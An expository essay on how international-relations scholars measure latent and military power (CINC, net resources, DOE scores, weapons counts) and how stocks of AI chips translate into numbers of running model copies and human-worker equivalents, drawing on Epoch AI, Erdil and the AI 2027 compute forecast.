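# Computing power as a measure of strength among AI agents and AI-equipped states

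## How realists measure latent power, and how well the measures predict wars

Scholars of international relations use a state's population, industry and income to estimate how strong it could become. In the wars and disputes on which they have tested these measures, the side with the higher score won roughly two times in three, and somewhat more often on the better measures. AI models now do some of the work that people used to do, and the supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once. A count of chips might therefore help measure a state's potential strength too, but it doesn't yet have a comparable record.

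### Anarchy and the balance of power

The counts come mostly from realism, the school of thought that explains the behaviour of states chiefly by the distribution of power among them. Realists start from anarchy, meaning the absence of any government above states. McCallion (2024) describes the consequences in *Grand strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities. A state under attack has no police to call. It also cannot be certain what its neighbours intend, so it cannot rely on their goodwill to survive and has to acquire the means to defend itself, a condition that realists call self-help. Some states have far more people and wealth than others, and no central authority evens out the difference, so weak states are exposed to strong ones.

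In this literature, "balance of power" can mean the distribution of capabilities, however lopsided, or a rough equilibrium in which no state can dominate the rest. States try to bring about such an equilibrium by forming alliances and breaking up other states' alliances (external balancing), or by converting their own wealth, technology and population into military force (internal balancing).

Measures of power need to count more than weapons because states can build up their own forces, which realists call internal balancing. The United States Army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers in 1939 and more than eight million in 1945. An analyst who compared only the armies of 1939 would have ranked the country well down the list of military powers and badly misjudged the coming war.

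### Latent power and actual power

John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, distinguishes latent power from actual power in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Latent power consists of the resources, chiefly population and wealth, from which a state could build military strength. Actual power, which he also calls military power, is strength already in usable form, such as weapons and trained forces. He identifies it mainly with armies and the ships and aircraft that support them. States differ in how much of their latent power they turn into military power. A rich state may decide that a large army is not worth the money, or may spend heavily on forces that cannot reach the enemy.

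Mearsheimer compares states over two centuries by wealth alone. He argues that a state cannot grow very rich without a large population, so a measure of wealth already captures much of the effect of population. From 1816 to about 1960, his measure combines iron and steel production with energy consumption. After that, it is national income. Nineteenth-century national accounts are poor, but records of pig iron and coal are fairly good, and in an industrial age they tracked the capacity to make guns and railways. By the later twentieth century, an advanced economy could grow without making more steel, so the old indicator no longer measured wealth well, as can happen with any index that rests on a single industry.

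### The Composite Index of National Capability

The most widely used index is broader. J. David Singer created the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on armed conflict. The current data set, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers every member of the state system from 1816 to 2022. *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2014) describes CINC as the discipline's most common way of putting a number on a state's power, and gives its formula, which in shorter symbols is:

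$$C_i = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(p_i + u_i + s_i + e_i + x_i + m_i)$$

Here C is the CINC score, and each term in the brackets is state i's share of a world total. In order, the six totals are population, urban population, iron and steel production, primary energy consumption, military expenditure and military personnel. For example, a state might have 20 percent of the world's people, 15 percent of its city dwellers, 30 percent of its iron and steel production, 22 percent of its energy consumption, 12 percent of its military spending and 9 percent of its military personnel. These shares add up to 108 percent, and dividing by six gives a CINC score of 18 percent, or 0.18.

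Every term is a share, so the scores of all states sum to one, and a state gains nothing by doubling its steel output if every other state does the same. That suits a theory in which only relative strength matters. The equal weights are harder to defend. Two of the six terms measure population, two heavy industry and two armed forces, so the index mixes latent with actual power. The state in the example is an industrial giant with a modest army, but it would still score 18 percent if it had 30 percent of the world's soldiers and 9 percent of its steel output, which is close to the reverse.

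Some of the resulting rankings look odd, and they are probably a poor guide to which armed forces would be harder to fight. In 2007, China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142. North Korea scored higher than Canada and more than three times as high as Israel.

### Beckley's objection: gross and net resources

Michael Beckley's article *The Power of Nations* (*International Security*, 2018) traces such oddities to a single error. CINC and gross domestic product (GDP) are gross measures, which add up what a country has and produces without deducting what it must spend to keep itself running. Beckley sorts these deductions into three kinds of cost. Production costs are the inputs that an economy uses up in making its output, along with damage such as pollution. Welfare costs are what a country spends to feed, treat, school and support its people. Security costs are what it spends to police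 its population and protect its territory. The remainder is the state's net resources, and only these can be used against a rival.

A poor country with a huge population can have an enormous economy but very little left over. Nineteenth-century China is the standard example. It had the largest economy in the world for most of the century, but its people ate most of what they produced, and it lost wars to Britain in 1842 and 1860 and to Japan in 1895.

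For most countries and most years, nobody recorded the three costs, so Beckley could not subtract them directly and instead used a proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per capita. GDP stands for the size of the economy and GDP per capita for its efficiency, on the reasoning that a country with a high income per person spends a smaller share of its output on subsistence and wastes less in production. Battle records give some support for including GDP per capita. Across several hundred battles fought from 1898 to 1987, armies from richer economies regularly beat armies from poorer ones.

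The proxy, GDP multiplied by income per head, can reverse a ranking based on GDP alone. Suppose state A has a GDP of 10 and a population of 10, and state B has a GDP of 6 and a population of 2. A's income per head is 1, so its proxy score is 10 × 1 = 10. B's income per head is 3, so its score is 6 × 3 = 18.

This is a strong assumption. GDP times GDP per capita equals GDP squared divided by population, so for a given GDP every additional person lowers the score, whereas in CINC every additional person raises it. If state B annexed a province with a GDP of 1 and a population of 4, its GDP would rise to 7 and its population to 6, and its score would fall from 18 to about 8. Beckley could accept that result, since empires have often found poor provinces expensive to hold. But the penalty is steep given that the province would also supply recruits and taxpayers, and no one has derived its size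 from actual budgets.

The online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes a gentler correction, surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. They subtract the minimum cost of keeping a country's population alive from its GDP. If subsistence costs 0.3 per person, A has 7 left and B has 5.4, so A is still ahead. The two are equal at a subsistence cost of 0.5, half of A's average income, and B leads only above that. Both corrections assume that supporting a population uses up some of a country's wealth, but they differ in how much they deduct, and for these two imaginary states the amount determines which is stronger.

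### How often the stronger side wins

Beckley tested the measures on 54 bilateral wars and 276 disputes (confrontations in which states threatened, displayed or used force). For each measure, he counted how often the side with the higher score won. The side with the larger GDP won 68 percent of the wars and 64 percent of the disputes. The figures were 70 and 64 percent for CINC, and 78 and 70 percent for the net-resources proxy.

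All of these measures beat a coin toss, and the proxy does best in both columns. In wars, however, its lead over CINC rests on only about four cases, since 70 percent of 54 is 38 and 78 percent is 42. Even if the two measures disagreed about only those four wars and the proxy got all four right, a fair coin would do as well one time in sixteen. If they disagreed about more wars and each got some right, the evidence is weaker still. The disputes are a better guide because the proxy's six-point lead there amounts to about 16 or 17 cases. Together, the results give decent grounds for thinking that gross measures leave something out, but they are much less useful for deciding whether multiplying by income per head is the right way to account for it.

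Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard measure, the capability ratio, is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes end. The ratio is one side's CINC score divided by the sum of both sides' scores, so a state with a score of 0.18 facing a state with 0.06 has a ratio of 0.75.

That finding is compatible with a success rate of 64 or 70 percent, because Carroll and Kenkel were scoring something different. A success rate is only the share of disputes won by the side with the higher number. It counts a ratio of 0.51 and a ratio of 0.99 as the same prediction, and it leaves out disputes without a winner. Carroll and Kenkel included stalemates, which are very common, and calculated how much probability a forecaster using a given measure would have put on the actual outcome. They then compared the result with that of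 a forecaster who knew only how often disputes in general end each way.

Scoring of this kind penalizes misplaced confidence. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Suppose every contest has a winner, and a forecaster always gives the stronger side a 70 percent chance and is right 70 percent of the time. The forecaster's average penalty is 0.61, about 12 percent lower than the 0.69 for someone who always says fifty-fifty. If the forecaster is right just as often but always claims 95 percent certainty, the average penalty rises to 0.93, well above 0.69. A measure can therefore be right about who wins two times in three and still be of little help in estimating how likely the win is, or whether anyone will win at all.

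Carroll and Kenkel kept CINC's six components but dropped the equal weights. They used a combination of machine-learning models to estimate from past disputes how both sides' components relate to the outcome. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio did. They also reran 18 other studies of pairs of states that had used power as a control variable, and in most of them DOE scores fitted the data better, including data the models had not seen. The six components therefore contain much information that simple averaging discards.

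CINC and GDP describe what a state has, and researchers can calculate them even for a country that has never fought. A DOE score estimates who would win, based on past disputes, so it is valid only while the link between resources and victory stays roughly the same. A resource with no history of disputes would provide no data for such an estimate.

*Material military power* (Souva 2023) measures states' strength from 1865 to 2019 by counting naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Souva argues that the common measures produce rankings that do not look right to informed observers, because they concentrate on latent power and include major weapons only indirectly. The side that was stronger on Souva's measure won about 80 percent of bilateral wars, compared with 69 percent for the side with greater net resources.

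| Measure | Beckley: 54 bilateral wars | Beckley: 276 disputes | Souva: bilateral wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% | |
| CINC | 70% | 64% | |
| Net resources (GDP × GDP per capita) | 78% | 70% | 69% |
| Weapons-based measure | | | about 80% |

The net-resources proxy scored 78 percent in one article and 69 percent in the other. Souva's data begin half a century later than CINC's, and the two lists of wars differ. Changing the list moved the score by nine points, more than the lead over CINC that Beckley reported, so comparing numbers across the two columns would be rash. Within Souva's list, however, the measure based on weapons scored eleven points higher than the one based on wealth.

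This is roughly what we would expect from the distinction between latent and actual power. Most wars between two states end before either can rebuild its economy around the fighting, so the weapons in stock at the start matter a great deal. Military budgets are an imperfect stand-in for those weapons. Modern War Institute's *How do you actually measure military capability* describes the Military Equipment Index, which adds up each country's medium and heavy equipment from 1970 to 2015 and adjusts for its technological level. Saudi Arabia accounts for more than 5 percent of the world's military spending but only about 1 percent of capability on that index. A forecaster who wants to know who would win a war next month should therefore count equipment. Latent power is useful for forecasts over ten or twenty years, when the stock of weapons must itself be predicted.

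The choice of measure usually makes little difference. *The Balance of Power and War* reports that the measures all correlate strongly with one another, since large rich countries tend to score high on everything. A comparison of two measures therefore depends on the minority of cases in which they disagree, which is one more reason why leads of a few points have been so hard to establish.

### How much power a great power needs

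Victory in war is hard to predict, and a state can matter a great deal without being able to beat the strongest one. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, instead asked which measures identify the great powers, the top rank of states. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) took a list of great powers between 1820 and 1990 on which scholars largely agree, checked how well common metrics fitted it, and identified the level a country had to reach on them to count as a great power.

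The thresholds for great-power status are lower than much of the debate about rising powers assumes. Great powers often had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP and still competed hard. The Soviet Union at its peak had about 44 percent of American GDP, and it kept the United States in an expensive rivalry for decades. By these standards China is already a great power, and it exceeds the Soviet peak on most metrics. Lind applies separate economic and military thresholds. Japan and Germany have great-power-sized economies but seem unlikely to build forces to match, while India and Russia are near the economic threshold but far below the military spending threshold.

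One can object that historians call a state a great power partly because it held its own against other great powers, so a metric that fits the list fits a judgement made with hindsight. The finding about ratios still holds. The Soviet Union was a serious rival without parity in output, which is evidence against treating a rival with 40 percent of the leader's resources as a minor player.

### Predicting whether a war breaks out

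The discussion so far concerns who wins or who can compete. Theories disagree about the separate question of whether a difference in power makes war more likely. Balance-of-power theory holds that rough equality keeps the peace, because nobody can stop a state that is much stronger than the rest. Power transition theory holds that equality is dangerous. In this theory, a dominant state keeps order on terms that suit it, and war becomes more likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up in power.

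*The Balance of Power and War* tests both theories with CINC scores for pairs of states between 1816 and 2014. One analysis counts each pair twice, once with each state as the possible aggressor, and finds that the stronger a state is relative to the other, the more likely it is to start a confrontation. This favours balance-of-power theory. The other analysis counts each pair once, ignores who started the confrontation, and finds that unequal pairs fight less than evenly matched ones, as power transition theory predicts. Both analyses use the same data and index, and the chapter does not explain why their results conflict. Both results could hold if confrontations cluster among near-equals and the slightly stronger side in those pairs tends to move first.

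Power explains little in either analysis. By the first model's coefficients, a tenfold advantage in CINC raises the odds that a state will start a confrontation by about a fifth. Sharing a border or being separated by only a short stretch of water raises those odds more than twentyfold.

*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that the field still has no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger disputes. Neglect of distance may be part of the reason. Armies lose strength as they travel, a decline that scholars call the loss-of-strength gradient, and the paper's full title criticizes researchers for forgetting it. A comparison of two national totals leaves it out. The choice of index also affects the results. When Carroll and Kenkel reran a 2008 study by Reed and others with DOE scores in place of the old ratio, the conclusion changed, and conflict was always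 most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangements also held most of the power. On this reading, the danger comes from a mismatch between what a state has and what it could take, and a measure of power covers only the second.

Researchers can also examine whether large shifts in power across the whole system are associated with war. Singer and colleagues devised a measure of these shifts, which the 2014 study of Kantian fractionalization uses as a five-year moving average. It is calculated by adding the absolute changes in every state's share of capabilities from one year to the next, then dividing by 2 × (1 − the smallest state's share). Suppose three states with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent move to 40, 40 and 20. The changes sum to 0.2, the divisor is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the result is 0.125. A value near zero means the shares barely changed. The measure does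 not distinguish the rise of a contented ally from the rise of a hostile challenger.

### The quarrels that never became wars

Every success rate above comes from fights that took place, which are an unrepresentative sample of disputes between states. Leaders, like researchers, can count soldiers and steel. A government that expects to lose will often give way or avoid the dispute altogether, so these cases never enter the data. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

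This effect can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 quarrels, 70 are lopsided, so the stronger side would win 95 percent of them, and 30 are close, so it would win 55 percent. If every quarrel led to a fight, the stronger side would win 83 of them. If the weaker side instead backed down in nine out of ten lopsided quarrels, only 37 fights would remain, 30 of them close, and the stronger side would win about 63 percent. The index would predict a smaller share of winners, even though neither it nor anyone's strength had changed, because the participants would have foreseen most of the lopsided outcomes and avoided those fights.

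A success rate of 64 or 70 percent therefore probably understates how much material power matters in world politics, since much of its effect lies in concessions made without a fight. But this selection effect does not justify dismissing a low success rate. It also means that the recorded disputes are disproportionately ones in which at least one government believed it had an advantage that the visible totals missed, and sometimes that government was right.

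The restriction to bilateral wars simplifies the comparison, because each side has a single score, but it removes another set of cases, including the two world wars. Latent power was meant to be a guide to wars like these, in which coalitions decided the result and industrial capacity had years to take effect.

### Resolve, strategy and the meaning of power

McCallion's example of what the totals miss is Afghanistan, which has few conventional capabilities but has driven out Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. Many Afghans were willing to die to keep foreigners from ruling them, while each great power came to lose more by trying to subdue the country than it could gain there. McCallion calls this difference in stakes the balance of resolve. An annual score for a country can't include resolve, because resolve varies from one conflict to another. In 2001 the United States would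 have fought very differently over Hawaii than it did over Helmand, though its CINC score would have been the same.

Strategy is hard to measure for a related reason. How good a plan is depends on the opponent's plan, and the best plans rely on surprise. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from the Marine Corps University, argues that power transition theorists who compare CINC scores or GDP in effect assume that both sides will mobilise everything they have. It also says they leave out readiness and the ability to project force over a distance. The article's cases are the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021 and the current war in Ukraine. In 1904 Russia was the much larger power, but it had to supply its army in Manchuria along thousands of kilometres of mostly single-track railway, while Japan fought close to home.

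These complaints reflect an old disagreement about what "power" means. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined it by its effects: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. This is close to what most people mean, but it is almost impossible to measure between countries, because one would have to know what B would have done otherwise. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, instead listed nine components of power. They include some that can be counted, such as population and industrial capacity, and some that can't, such as national morale and the quality of diplomacy. Most researchers have kept only the countable ones. Mearsheimer defends that choice on principle, arguing that if power means getting one's way, the winner is more powerful by definition, and power can no longer explain why it won.

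Defining power as resources avoids circular explanations, but anyone who builds an index must then show that its resources lead to results. This will be hard for a measure based on computing hardware, because there is no two-century list of contests between AI-equipped rivals to test it on. Its ranking would have to come from figures that outsiders can obtain before a contest starts, and it would have to outperform GDP and net resources on a common list of contests. The most useful tests would be cases in which chips and GDP give different rankings. Chips are expensive and rich countries buy most of them, so an index that merely ranked rich countries first could match the 68 percent that GDP achieved in Beckley's wars without adding anything.

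## How a stock of chips becomes a number of running copies

Developers train an AI model once, producing a large file of numbers called weights. Running the trained model is called inference, and the hardware used for it is called inference compute. A company can load the same weights onto many chips and serve thousands of separate streams of work at the same time. Each stream has its own instructions and record of the text read and written so far, and counts as one running copy. Nobody keeps a public register of running copies, so outsiders have to estimate the number from the hardware.

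The estimate starts from tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each usually a word or part of one. If T is the number of tokens that a stock of chips can write per second, and s is the number that each copy writes per second, the number of copies is

$$N = \frac{T}{s}$$

Chips that can generate a million tokens per second in total could run 20,000 copies of a model at 50 tokens per second each. Neither the total nor the speed per copy is a fixed property of the chips. The total depends on the model, on how much text each copy has to keep in context, and on how many copies share a set of chips. The operator chooses the speed per copy, and a higher speed usually lowers the total.

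### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, works through the conversion from chips to running copies for one model on one machine. The model is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. The machine is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, from the Blackwell generation, wired together closely enough to act as one large processor.

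A request begins with the prompt, which may include instructions, documents and earlier conversation. The whole prompt is available at once, so the chips process its tokens in parallel, in a stage called prefill. For each token, the model computes numbers that it will need when processing later tokens, and stores them in memory in the key-value cache, or KV cache. Each copy has its own cache, which distinguishes it from the others, since all copies have the same weights. In Epoch AI's example, a prompt of 8,000 tokens produces a cache of about 280 megabytes.

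The model then writes its reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips fetch the weights from memory, fetch the copy's cache, do the arithmetic and add an entry to the cache. Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so fetching the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds per token, or 0.87 seconds for a reply of 1,000 tokens. The arithmetic for the whole reply takes less than a millisecond. A rack that served only one copy would therefore spend almost all its time waiting for memory, and its speed would be limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data travels from memory to the processors.

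### Sharing the weights

Operators get around this by serving many copies in a batch. The chips fetch the weights once, use them to compute the next token for every copy in the batch, and only then fetch them again. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the rule for the simplest case, a single chip with short prompts. In slightly altered symbols, the time per token is

$$t = \max\left(\frac{pW}{M},\ \frac{2Wb}{F}\right)$$

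where W is the number of weights, p the bytes that each weight occupies, M the memory bandwidth, b the number of copies in the batch and F the arithmetic operations that the chip can do per second. The first term is the time needed to fetch the weights. The second is the time for the arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight for each copy. Only the second term grows with the batch, so extra copies cost nothing until the two terms are equal, at b = pF/2M. Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers use as a common unit, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on one-byte weights and fetch 3.3 × 10¹² bytes. For that chip, the two terms are equal at a batch of about 300 copies, whatever the size of the model.

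Long contexts reduce the savings from batching, because copies can share the weights but not their caches. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, whose weights occupy 244 gigabytes. With 100,000 tokens of context, each copy has a 36-gigabyte cache, and the chips must read all of it for every token they write. In a batch of more than seven copies, the caches take longer to read than the weights, and a bigger batch saves little. Some newer designs compress the cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token of context, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2, but it needs more arithmetic. Erdil finds that models of this kind can reach the chips' arithmetic limit before their bandwidth limit at contexts of only ten thousand tokens.

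Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache in the same way. Reading prompts mostly uses arithmetic and writing replies mostly uses bandwidth, so a well-run rack does both at once, processing new prompts while it waits on memory for the replies. With B copies in the batch, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply, Epoch AI puts the time for one round, in milliseconds, at

$$t = \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B)$$

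The first term is the time spent on arithmetic for all the copies. The second is the time spent fetching the weights, plus half a millisecond per copy for the caches. The two are equal at 869 copies, when the rack generates about 667,000 tokens per second, or about 770 per copy. If the operator doubles the number of copies to 1,738, total output stays the same and each copy runs at half the speed. When prompts grow to 25,000 tokens, the two terms are equal at 130 copies.

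### How many copies the world's chips could run

Epoch AI extended this calculation to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million or so chips, enough for 48,000 racks, made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI also compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs on real hardware and found that chips achieved about 65 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their advertised bandwidth. With both adjustments, it estimates that a GB200 rack processing 8,000-token prompts generates about 400,000 tokens per second.

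| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second | Copies per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 12,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 300 |

The token totals come from Epoch AI. We calculated the numbers of copies by dividing those totals by 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest speed users will accept, and then by 48,000 racks. At that speed, the operator is using batches far larger than the crossover batch, which allows more copies to run but leaves each one only just fast enough.

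Making a prompt sixteen times as long cuts the number of copies by a factor of forty. The model has to relate each token in a prompt to all the earlier ones, so this part of the work grows with the square of the length. Short questions are near the top row. Requests from coding agents (models that do programming work over many steps) average around 25,000 tokens, and their sessions can run to several hundred thousand.

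The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for such agents. Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange in which the chips process the whole prompt from scratch. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which runs hardware benchmarks, describes real agent traffic as a long series of turns that reuse much of the earlier context. If the operator keeps an agent's cache in memory between turns, the chips have to process only what is new.

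Basing the estimate on a better model would probably lower it instead. Kimi K2.6 was not the best model available in May 2026, and the better ones probably cost more to run. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per token for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that half of that price was margin and that Moonshot sold Kimi K2.6 close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to serve. On that guess, the range falls from 14–570 million copies to about 4–150 million. The calculation also assumes that every Blackwell chip runs finished models, although companies use many of them for training and experiments. It leaves out the other 60 percent of the world's supply.

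Whatever the current capacity is, it is growing quickly. Epoch AI expects the capacity to run a fixed model at a fixed prompt length to grow 3.4-fold a year. Total arithmetic throughput has been growing at that rate and total memory bandwidth at 4.1-fold a year, and the slower of the two limits growth in the long run.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The floor of 35 tokens per second is a choice, and the number of running copies depends on it. To illustrate, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the *AI 2027* scenario's supplement on computing power, imagines 1,000 specialised inference chips from 2027, each with the bandwidth of 200 H100s and 17.8 terabytes of memory. They run a model with 10 trillion weights, which takes up 5 terabytes.

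To run as many copies as possible, the operator puts the whole model on every chip and fills the remaining memory with caches. Dean sets aside 11 terabytes per chip for caches, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each, or 440,000 copies across the 1,000 chips. To write one token for every copy it runs, a chip reads 16 terabytes of weights and caches. It reads 720 terabytes per second, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second. To make each copy faster, the operator instead spreads the model over a group of ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group. A group reads about 5.3 terabytes per token at 7,200 terabytes per second, so each copy writes 1,350 tokens per second, but the 1,000 chips now run only 1,000 copies.

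The maximum of 440,000 copies assumes heavily compressed caches, at 25 gigabytes per copy. A conventional design with the model dimensions that Dean lists would need about ten times as much, so the maximum would be closer to 44,000. There would still be a trade-off between the number of copies and their speed.

The fast copies run 30 times as quickly, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. For each token a copy generates, the chips fetch the weights as often as before, but far fewer copies share each fetch.

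Erdil's model also includes the time chips spend communicating. A language model computes each token in a sequence of layers, and chips that share a model have to exchange results several times per layer. Spreading the model over more chips shortens the time each one spends fetching weights but lengthens these exchanges, so beyond some number of chips, adding more makes the model slower. A single copy of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, runs fastest on 48 H100s, at 122 tokens per second. An economical arrangement of the same model uses 8 chips to serve 58 copies at 61 tokens per second each, and costs 1.31 dollars per million tokens. At Erdil's rental price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, the 48 chips cost 96 dollars an hour and produce about 440,000 tokens, which comes to nearly 220 dollars per million tokens, or about 170 times the cost per token for twice the speed.

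Commercial providers would not go that far for ordinary customers, but they do not run models at the speed where each token costs least either. Erdil found that actual prices and speeds are consistent with customers valuing a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed. If so, operators already run far fewer copies than their chips could support, because customers will pay for faster ones. As a rule of thumb, a model's top speed also falls with the square root of its number of weights, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast at best.

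Dean expects a leading AI company to choose a middle course between many slow copies and a few fast ones, running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of that year. These copies would do AI research using about 6 percent of the company's computing power. Two companies with identical chips could report copy counts that differ by a factor of hundreds, so a compute index that counts copies has to use the same speed, model and context length for everyone it compares. Such a count doesn't measure whether many slow copies accomplish more than a few fast ones.

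### From copies to workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to express OpenAI's running copies as a number of human workers. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models. From the hardware and figures on ChatGPT's use, it estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A copy that writes 35 tokens per second around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day, so this output is equivalent to about 6.3 million copies.

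One way to convert tokens into workers is to use the speed of human thought. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on the assumed speed of thought. Dean assumes ten words per second, which lowers the estimate to about 50 million.

Another way to estimate the number of copies is to count the tokens a model uses to finish a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long software tasks take people and whether models can complete them. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output corresponds to the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

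Estimating the population from cost gives a much smaller number. Epoch AI priced the one-hour task at 1 to 10 dollars for GPT-5 and 50 to 100 dollars for a software engineer. At the same price of 10 dollars per million tokens, the daily output would cost 190 million dollars, enough to pay between 240,000 and 475,000 engineers for a day. Others have divided a stock of computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain, which gives only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI.

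| Yardstick | Workers per copy | Workers from OpenAI's 2025 output |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 13 | 80 million |
| Hours on duty (24 against 8) | 3 | 19 million |
| Software tasks completed | 0.4 to 4 | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Price of tokens against wages | 0.04 to 0.08 | 240,000 to 475,000 |
| Arithmetic of a human brain | 0.02 | 100,000 |

The rows for hours and price, and the numbers of workers per copy, are calculated from Epoch AI's inputs and a speed of 35 tokens per second. Epoch AI's own estimate, which combines speed of thought with tasks completed, has a median of 7 million workers and a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

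Tasks are the best of these measures because they connect tokens to finished work. Comparing speed of thought assumes that a token of a model's reasoning is equal to a token of human thinking, which there is little reason to expect. Price is a poor measure of strength because a fall in token prices would shrink the estimated population even if the chips were doing the same work. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed reached an answer similar to the task-based one by estimating that an H100 does an hour of expert labour in half an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of 960,000 experts at any moment, or 2.9 million eight-hour days of work every 24 hours. But both estimates cover only tasks that models can already do.

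Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, cites OpenAI's own records showing that in August 2026 its research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday, with the typical researcher running four agents. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Spending on compute had risen 40-fold, and Tunguz calculates that it bought three times the work-hours. An index based on spending would have shown a much larger gain in strength than one based on hours, and neither would have measured how often people had to step in.

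The best models also cannot yet replace an employee outright. In a test from November 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group gave six models tasks from its own work. The models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### The estimates of late 2026

The most recent world estimate, from Li and Bye (2026) in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, covers the chips that manufacturers will have made by the end of 2027. Li and Bye start from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production. They calculate how many GB300-class chips the memory would supply from 2025 to 2027, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. With today's most capable models, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A week has 168 hours and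 a full-time job takes about 40, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees, and the range corresponds to about 33 to 167 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

Dean's April 2025 hardware forecast is close to later estimates. It put the world's stock at 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's chip counts imply about 21 million, if each of the 3.4 million Blackwell chips counts as 2.5 H100s and together they made up 40 percent of the total. Memory bandwidth gives a similar figure. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, equivalent to 19 million H100s at Dean's figure of 3.6 terabytes per second each. Dean expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the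 capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

The numbers of copies are harder to compare, because Dean's 300,000 to 600,000 covers one company's research agents rather than the whole world. But Dean's densest arrangement runs 2.2 copies for each H100's worth of bandwidth. If the 100 million H100-equivalents that Dean forecast for the end of 2027 all ran that way, there would be about 220 million copies, somewhat above the top of Li and Bye's range for leading models. The two estimates are close, given how little Dean or Li and Bye could know about the size of the models involved. The copies' skills have developed more slowly than the scenario supposed. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress so far at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

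The H100-equivalent has become a doubtful unit for counting copies. It compares chips by how fast they do arithmetic, and by that measure a Blackwell chip is worth about two and a half of the older H200. But Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark on which a GB300 sustained 57.5 agents per chip, about 41 times the H200's 1.4. NVIDIA attributes the advantage to linking 72 chips into one unit, which lets them share a large model among many agents. These are the manufacturer's results for one model at one required speed, and the gap would probably be narrower at a speed that suited the older chip better. Even so, two states with the same number of H100-equivalents could differ widely in how many agents they could run.

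In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips for inference by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by their arithmetic performance (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold on this index, while computing capacity, which counts only arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold.

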